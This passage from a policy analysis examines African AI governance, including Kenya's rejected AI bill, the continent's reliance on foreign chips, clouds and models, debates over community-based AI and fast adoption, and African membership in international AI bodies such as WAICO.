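**Legal powers.** The strategy is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030* notes. Senator Karen Nyamu tried to fill the gap with the Artificial Intelligence Bill, which had its first reading on 2 April 2026, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes it as borrowing heavily from the EU's Act. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, sets out what it would have created:

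- an AI Commissioner to register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the rules
- an AI Authority to set standards and run sandboxes
- an advisory committee on new risks
- fines of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or a percentage of turnover, and prison terms of up to two years for offences such as harmful deepfakes

The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October because it thought the penalties were too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi agrees that many Kenyan AI firms are small start-ups with thin margins. In December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee wanted legislation to wait for a national policy. Policy usually comes before legislation, but waiting leaves Kenya without a dedicated AI regulator for now. The Data Protection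 Act and a 2018 cybercrime law cover AI only partly.

Kenya's government put the cost of its AI strategy at 152 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion), or roughly 30 billion shillings a year. Kimani (2025) calls this a budget in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, but The Standard reports that the government has yet to fully resolve how to pay for it. The total also doesn't show how much would go to regulation, since the roadmap includes plans for three national AI data centres and a national language model.

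On this evidence, Kenya could probably run a few supervised trials through its existing regulators, and it has a real consultation process to build on. It doesn't yet have the powers or reliable funding to supervise AI across the economy and keep revising the rules. The OECD's advice to strengthen existing bodies first therefore looks more realistic for Kenya than setting up three new ones, which would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

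### Do African states already shape digital rules?

Chatham House's Africa Programme, which is separate from Buchser's old team, takes a more positive view. The introduction to a 2026 episode of Chatham House's podcast *Africa Aware* describes African states as "not merely adopters of digital norms" but as shaping the regulation of data protection and cybersecurity. The guests were Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, and Neema Lugangira, the founding chair of a network of African parliamentarians on internet governance. The Africa Programme also accepts that progress is uneven because of infrastructure gaps, the cost of broadband, unreliable energy and fragmented regulation.

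Some evidence supports the claim. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention two years before the EU adopted the GDPR, and most African states now have data protection laws. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* lists five countries that recently adopted measures on AI safety: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria. The index's researchers attribute differences between countries to administrative, technical and financial capacity, not a lack of political ambition. The Kenyan committee also showed some independence when it rejected a bill based on European law.

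But states can write rules without originating them. Yilma and Mutung'u say the first African laws on data protection and cybercrime drew directly on European ones. An African rule that governments elsewhere copied, or that a large technology company adopted worldwide, would be better evidence of influence, but there is no example in the podcast's introduction.

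## How far does Africa depend on foreign AI firms, and what say does it have in global rules?

African governments and companies get most of their AI from abroad, including chips, cloud services and models. Their say in international rules varies widely by organisation. For example, thirteen African states belong to a new China-led AI organisation, but none has joined the main American pact on AI supply chains.

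### What comes from abroad

Africa has about 1% of the world's data-centre capacity and uses it mostly to run models trained elsewhere, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), an analysis from the South African Institute of International Affairs. Electricity limits how fast that capacity can grow. The Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, says the continent generates 3% of the world's electricity, and the MIT Kuo Sharper Center estimates that 600 million Africans have none. Data centres in Africa may also be foreign-owned. Amazon and Google are both establishing them in South Africa, according to Xinhua's *South Africa seeks bigger role in global AI value chain* (2026).

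Developers who cannot afford their own hardware rent it from cloud providers, as do some projects that aim to make Africa more independent. Hilda Barasa, a Kenya-based adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, says that several open-source African AI projects run on Google Cloud and receive grants from Meta, according to iAfrica.

In 2025 Lacina Koné, who heads the intergovernmental digital policy organisation Smart Africa, said that more than 1,000 African start-ups were using models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on servers outside the continent. The figure comes from rough captions in IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), and Koné gave no source for it, so it is best treated as an estimate.

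OpenAI and DeepSeek also create different kinds of dependence. OpenAI keeps its leading models on servers it controls and can cut a customer off. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a start-up can keep its own copy whatever DeepSeek does later. But the start-up still needs somewhere to run that copy, which may well be a foreign cloud.

**Training data.** Foreign developers also depend on Africans, whose text and speech they need to make their models work in African languages. Koné counts more than 2,000 such languages. For many of them, the text available on the web is scarce or poor. An audit cited in Kathleen Siminyu's Chatham House essay found the data totally deficient for at least 15 poorly represented languages, some of which may not be African.

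### What a supplier can do to a dependent user

A company that has built its product around one supplier's model may have to pay more if the price rises, or rebuild the product. A hospital or ministry may find switching even harder, because it has to move records and retrain staff.

A supplier can also attach conditions before it provides anything. Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. According to iAfrica, the project stalled after the government held back from committing to the computing purchases the companies wanted. Kenya might not have been able to afford that commitment.

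A supplier's government can also cut off supply by refusing to license exports of advanced chips, even when both companies want the sale. South African officials had this kind of risk in mind when they drafted a national AI policy in April 2026. They called the country's reliance on American and Chinese hardware a strategic vulnerability (Ndlovu, 2026, *Draft AI policy*).

Bad service in local languages is less dramatic but probably more common. A global company earns little from a language whose speakers are few or poor, so it has little reason to collect better data or test its product properly in that language. Users with no alternative must put up with the mistakes.

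### Siminyu on community-based AI

In the 2024 collection from Krasodomski and colleagues, Siminyu proposes community-based AI, meaning tools and datasets made by the people who will use them. She warns that the rules of "global" technology that is really Western may fit badly in places its makers don't know, and that such technology may keep people there from building their own.

Her evidence on quality includes 2023 tests by Lelapa AI, a South African lab. Lelapa compared ChatGPT in Zulu with models that native-language teams had built for a small group of languages. The smaller models were significantly better at identifying names. In translation, GPT-3.5 scored zero on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human's. BLEU normally counts matching sequences of up to four words, so a translation can get some words right and still score zero.

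These results are out of date, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Newer models handle widely spoken African languages such as Swahili and Yoruba far better, though generally still less well than English. Languages with little digital text tend to do worst. Siminyu predicted that community-based AI would probably outperform global tools on local questions, but that is harder to assume now than in 2024. An organisation choosing a model for Zulu would have to test the current ones.

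But her point about who chooses the problems still applies even if the models improve. In 2021 the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, held a challenge on leishmaniasis, a disease of poverty whose existing treatment was long, painful and sometimes toxic. More than 350 volunteers took part and identified several promising drugs, which the non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative went on to evaluate. A commercial lab could have done the same work, but the disease had attracted little funding.

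Siminyu also wants communities to keep control of their data. She takes as her example Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that collected Māori-language recordings and text. It feared that a foreign company would use the data to build products and sell them back to Māori people, so it wrote a licence that allows access only in line with Māori customs and values. Such a licence helps a community negotiate, but it is less useful against a company that takes the data anyway, unless the community can find out and afford to sue.

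Community-based AI also depends partly on big technology companies. Siminyu mentions Google DeepMind's scholarships at universities in South Africa and Uganda as part of the growing African AI scene. This support may do a lot of good, but a company can end a scholarship or grant as easily as it can end a service.

### Gwagwa on AI and colonialism

Arthur Gwagwa's essay in the same collection focuses more on values. He argues that for many countries, whether American or Chinese AI wins is secondary because both are foreign. He says American systems emphasise individual autonomy and turn social relationships into commodities, while Chinese systems promote social control. Neither may suit African societies that put more weight on community and consensus.

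Gwagwa calls the EU's approach a form of paternalism because African states may comply with the AI Act to keep access to European markets, even though nobody forces them to. He is also sceptical of some African claims to sovereignty. Senegal moved government data onto domestic servers, but its national data centre, opened in 2021, was Chinese-built.

Gwagwa's alternative is an "overlapping consensus", a set of shared rules that draws substantially on values from Europe and the Global South. African values such as ubuntu, which stresses harmony and the common good, would help shape rules for everyone. He thinks the debate should perhaps be centred in the southern hemisphere and led by communities with a history of colonial rule.

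The essay explains the problem better than the solution. It treats African values as fairly uniform, although Gwagwa accepts that communal values have downsides. It also doesn't explain what ubuntu would require of, say, a credit-scoring system. Daily Maverick (2025) raised the same difficulty about South African policy, asking how an official would apply ubuntu when buying technology or turn it into a technical standard. Until someone answers these questions, negotiators have no specific clause based on ubuntu to propose.

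### Is fast adoption more important than ownership?

The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, has made the best-known case for adopting AI quickly. In *Governing in the Age of AI*, Chimboza and Waita (2025) argue that African public services are under pressure because more than 60% of Africans are under 25 and the population may double by 2050, while governments have little tax revenue and heavy debts. AI could help governments do more with the same money, for example by speeding up diagnosis or giving farmers better advice. Chimboza and Waita conclude that the biggest financial risk is the long-term cost of inaction, not the cost of adoption. They also expect delay to deepen reliance on foreign products, because countries that wait will have fewer skills and companies of their own.

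They do not dismiss ownership. Their recommendations include computing centres, regional networks for sharing capacity, and small language models that run on phones and laptops. They therefore disagree with Siminyu and Gwagwa mostly about what to do first and how much harm a few years of dependence would cause.

Some of the paper's evidence for adopting AI quickly is weaker than it looks. One of its main examples is Irembo, Rwanda's platform for online public services, which cut processing times by 80% and saves citizens 40 million working hours a year. Chimboza and Waita acknowledge that Irembo did this without AI, so its results are a good argument for digital public services but don't show what a government would gain by adding AI now instead of in three years.

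*Africa's AI moment* (2025), an opinion piece in African Business, goes further and describes AI as an opportunity that does not depend on imported technologies. That is hard to reconcile with Koné's start-ups or with where the chips come from.

In 2026 the Tony Blair Institute applied a similar argument to all countries. Its *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no state can be self-sufficient in AI, and that states which fail to adopt it at scale risk losing part of their sovereignty to those that do. The accompanying press release, *AI isolationism would be a mistake* (2026), recommends a framework called "Control, Steer, Depend". As the name suggests, a government would decide what it must control, what it can influence and where it can accept dependence.

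SAIIA argues that whoever owns the machines sets the terms, so a country can have a data protection act and a national strategy and still have only "rented" sovereignty. As a remedy, it proposes that the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes South Africa and China, pool their resources.

Both sides accept that any country will depend on others. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to decide for itself on the data, infrastructure and software its society uses, and it cannot require every African state to make its own chips. SAIIA itself defines sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies. Pooling through BRICS would also leave African members relying on China, the only member whose sovereignty SAIIA does not describe as rented.

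But adopting AI quickly can leave a government with less choice later. Once it has trained its staff on one company's tools and stored its records in that company's cloud, leaving becomes expensive. According to iAfrica, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance made a related criticism of Anthropic's partnership with Rwanda, arguing that although Rwanda gets training and better public services, Anthropic gets somebody else to absorb the cost of adoption.

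In *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI*, Barasa (2026) writes that governments will make the most consequential decisions quietly, in procurement contracts, budget talks and partnership agreements. She works for the institute that argues for fast adoption, so supporters and critics of fast adoption agree on more than their slogans suggest. A government could adopt a foreign system quickly and still insist on the right to take its data elsewhere, a limit on price rises and tests in local languages. Neema Iyer, who founded the Ugandan civic technology organisation Pollicy, told the IGF session that civil society groups should take part in procurement too, asking who pays for a system and who benefits.

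AI systems described as "sovereign" can still depend on foreign firms. In March 2026 Smart Africa announced a pilot of "sovereign AI" in five African countries, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Smart Africa, MeetKai Launch Sovereign AI Infrastructure Pilot in Five African Countries* (2026). The countries may gain useful skills and more control over their data, but they will still be using a system supplied by MeetKai, an American company.

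### South Africa's refusal to choose

South Africa has tried to keep its options open by dealing with both the United States and China. In August 2026 its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, rejected the idea that the country must align with either one (van Rooyen, 2026, *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral*).

South Africa welcomes American data centres, and its science ministry signed a letter of intent with Huawei in 2025 to deploy and localise advanced technology. The science minister, Blade Nzimande, met the company again in July 2026, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026). In November President Cyril Ramaphosa said at Stanford University that South Africa wanted to take part in the "origination and innovation" of AI. He welcomed foreign investors provided they help build local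 capabilities.

Neutrality has done South Africa little harm so far because nobody has forced it to choose sides. The most likely test is Pax Silica, an American pact on the AI supply chain, covering chips, minerals and energy. It began in December 2025 and had 24 signatories by August 2026, including Japan, India and the EU. Malatsi indicated to TechCentral that South Africa had not been invited. The pact is not binding, but members may get better access to chips and investment. The US State Department also intends to put $250 million into a fund for critical minerals, and American officials have warned countries against joining both Pax Silica and its Chinese rival. Malatsi responded that neutrality lets the government consider every offer on its merits, but that doesn't explain how it would get advanced chips if Washington reserved them for partners.

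South Africa can offer minerals in return, since it mines roughly 70% of the world's platinum and 38% of its manganese. Adams (2026), in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused*, adds that it has about 88% of known reserves of platinum-group metals, which parts of the chip and data-centre industries need, and that it has the largest data-centre market in Africa. Few other African states have these advantages, so South Africa's approach may not work for a small importer. Minerals also bring influence only if a government is prepared to bargain with them.

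### Which bodies write the rules?

No single body makes international rules for AI. African states are well represented in some and absent from others:

- **United Nations.** Every African state has a seat and a vote. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 covers AI but is not binding.
- **G20.** South Africa and the African Union are both members. South Africa held the presidency in 2025 and set up an AI task force, at whose launch Malatsi called for Africa to be "an active shaper of global AI governance".
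- **OECD.** Its AI principles have influenced policy well beyond its members, none of which is African.
- **Council of Europe.** This body of 46 European states adopted a binding AI treaty in May 2024 and opened it to countries elsewhere. The ten non-European states that officially took part in the talks included Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay, but no African country, as Thomas Schneider records in the Chatham House collection.
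- **World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).** China proposed this body, which has its headquarters in Shanghai and opened with 29 founding members in July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including those that joined soon afterwards. The 13 African ones are Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia.
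- **Digital Cooperation Organisation.** This smaller intergovernmental group has launched an AI treaty of its own. African Eye Report's *5th General Assembly* names Ghana, the Gambia, Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria among the countries whose interests it should serve, but gives little detail.

So far, WAICO deals more with cooperation than with rules. Its priorities are training, joint research, matching countries' needs with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. Malatsi says membership carries no binding commitments.

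### Why include more African states?

One argument, based on legitimacy, is that if rules affect people in Kenya or Senegal, their governments should help write them. This is the core of Gwagwa's complaint about the AI Act, although the EU could reply that it made the law for its own market.

African participants would also know about harms that others miss. Siminyu points out that poor governance of social media led to violence in countries where companies had not invested in proper oversight. She argues that a company should not reuse a British or American risk assessment for Kenya. People who label data for AI companies have reported poor working conditions and exposure to disturbing material. Countries where many of them live therefore have a direct interest in labour standards that a negotiator from a richer country might overlook.

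The argument from bargaining power is that states can get terms as a group that none could get alone. Koné told the IGF session that no African nation could build an AI system by itself. Smart Africa has therefore set up an Africa AI Council to work on computing power, datasets, algorithms, governance and markets across the continent.

### Does a seat bring influence?

The Council of Europe's talks suggest that countries outside Europe can change a treaty's text. According to Schneider, European governments and campaigners had to accept that they could not simply transfer their own system to the rest of the world. The final treaty lets each country meet its obligations through its own laws and institutions. But the non-European countries included the United States and Japan as well as Uruguay, so it's hard to tell whether a state without much computing power could have won that flexibility.

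WAICO will be a more direct test of African influence. African states make up about a third of its members and could have considerable weight in its Council, which will make the decisions, if they vote together and the rules give each state an equal vote. But China started the organisation, hosts it and has far more AI capacity than most other members. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be genuine pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

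The larger problem at the moment is the lack of a common position. The African Union hoped its Continental AI Strategy would help members speak together at the UN, but only 13 of its 55 members are on SESEC's list for WAICO. Egypt, Nigeria and Rwanda, all active in AI policy, are not. Kenya is on the list and is also among the countries named in connection with the Digital Cooperation Organisation's treaty. Governments may have good reasons for these choices, but they seem to be making them separately.

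Expertise matters as well as data centres. SAIIA argues that leadership abroad depends on capability at home, and cites South Africa's draft AI policy as a warning. Malatsi withdrew the draft in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. Officials had used generative AI to help write it and had not checked the results.

A seat in negotiations over AI rules can be worth having even for states without computing power, especially where states vote on a text and negotiators bring specific proposals. It helps much less with access to chips and cloud services, which companies and their home governments control. African states would probably gain more access by buying together, since a supplier that can refuse one small ministry's terms would risk more business by refusing the same terms from 20 governments.
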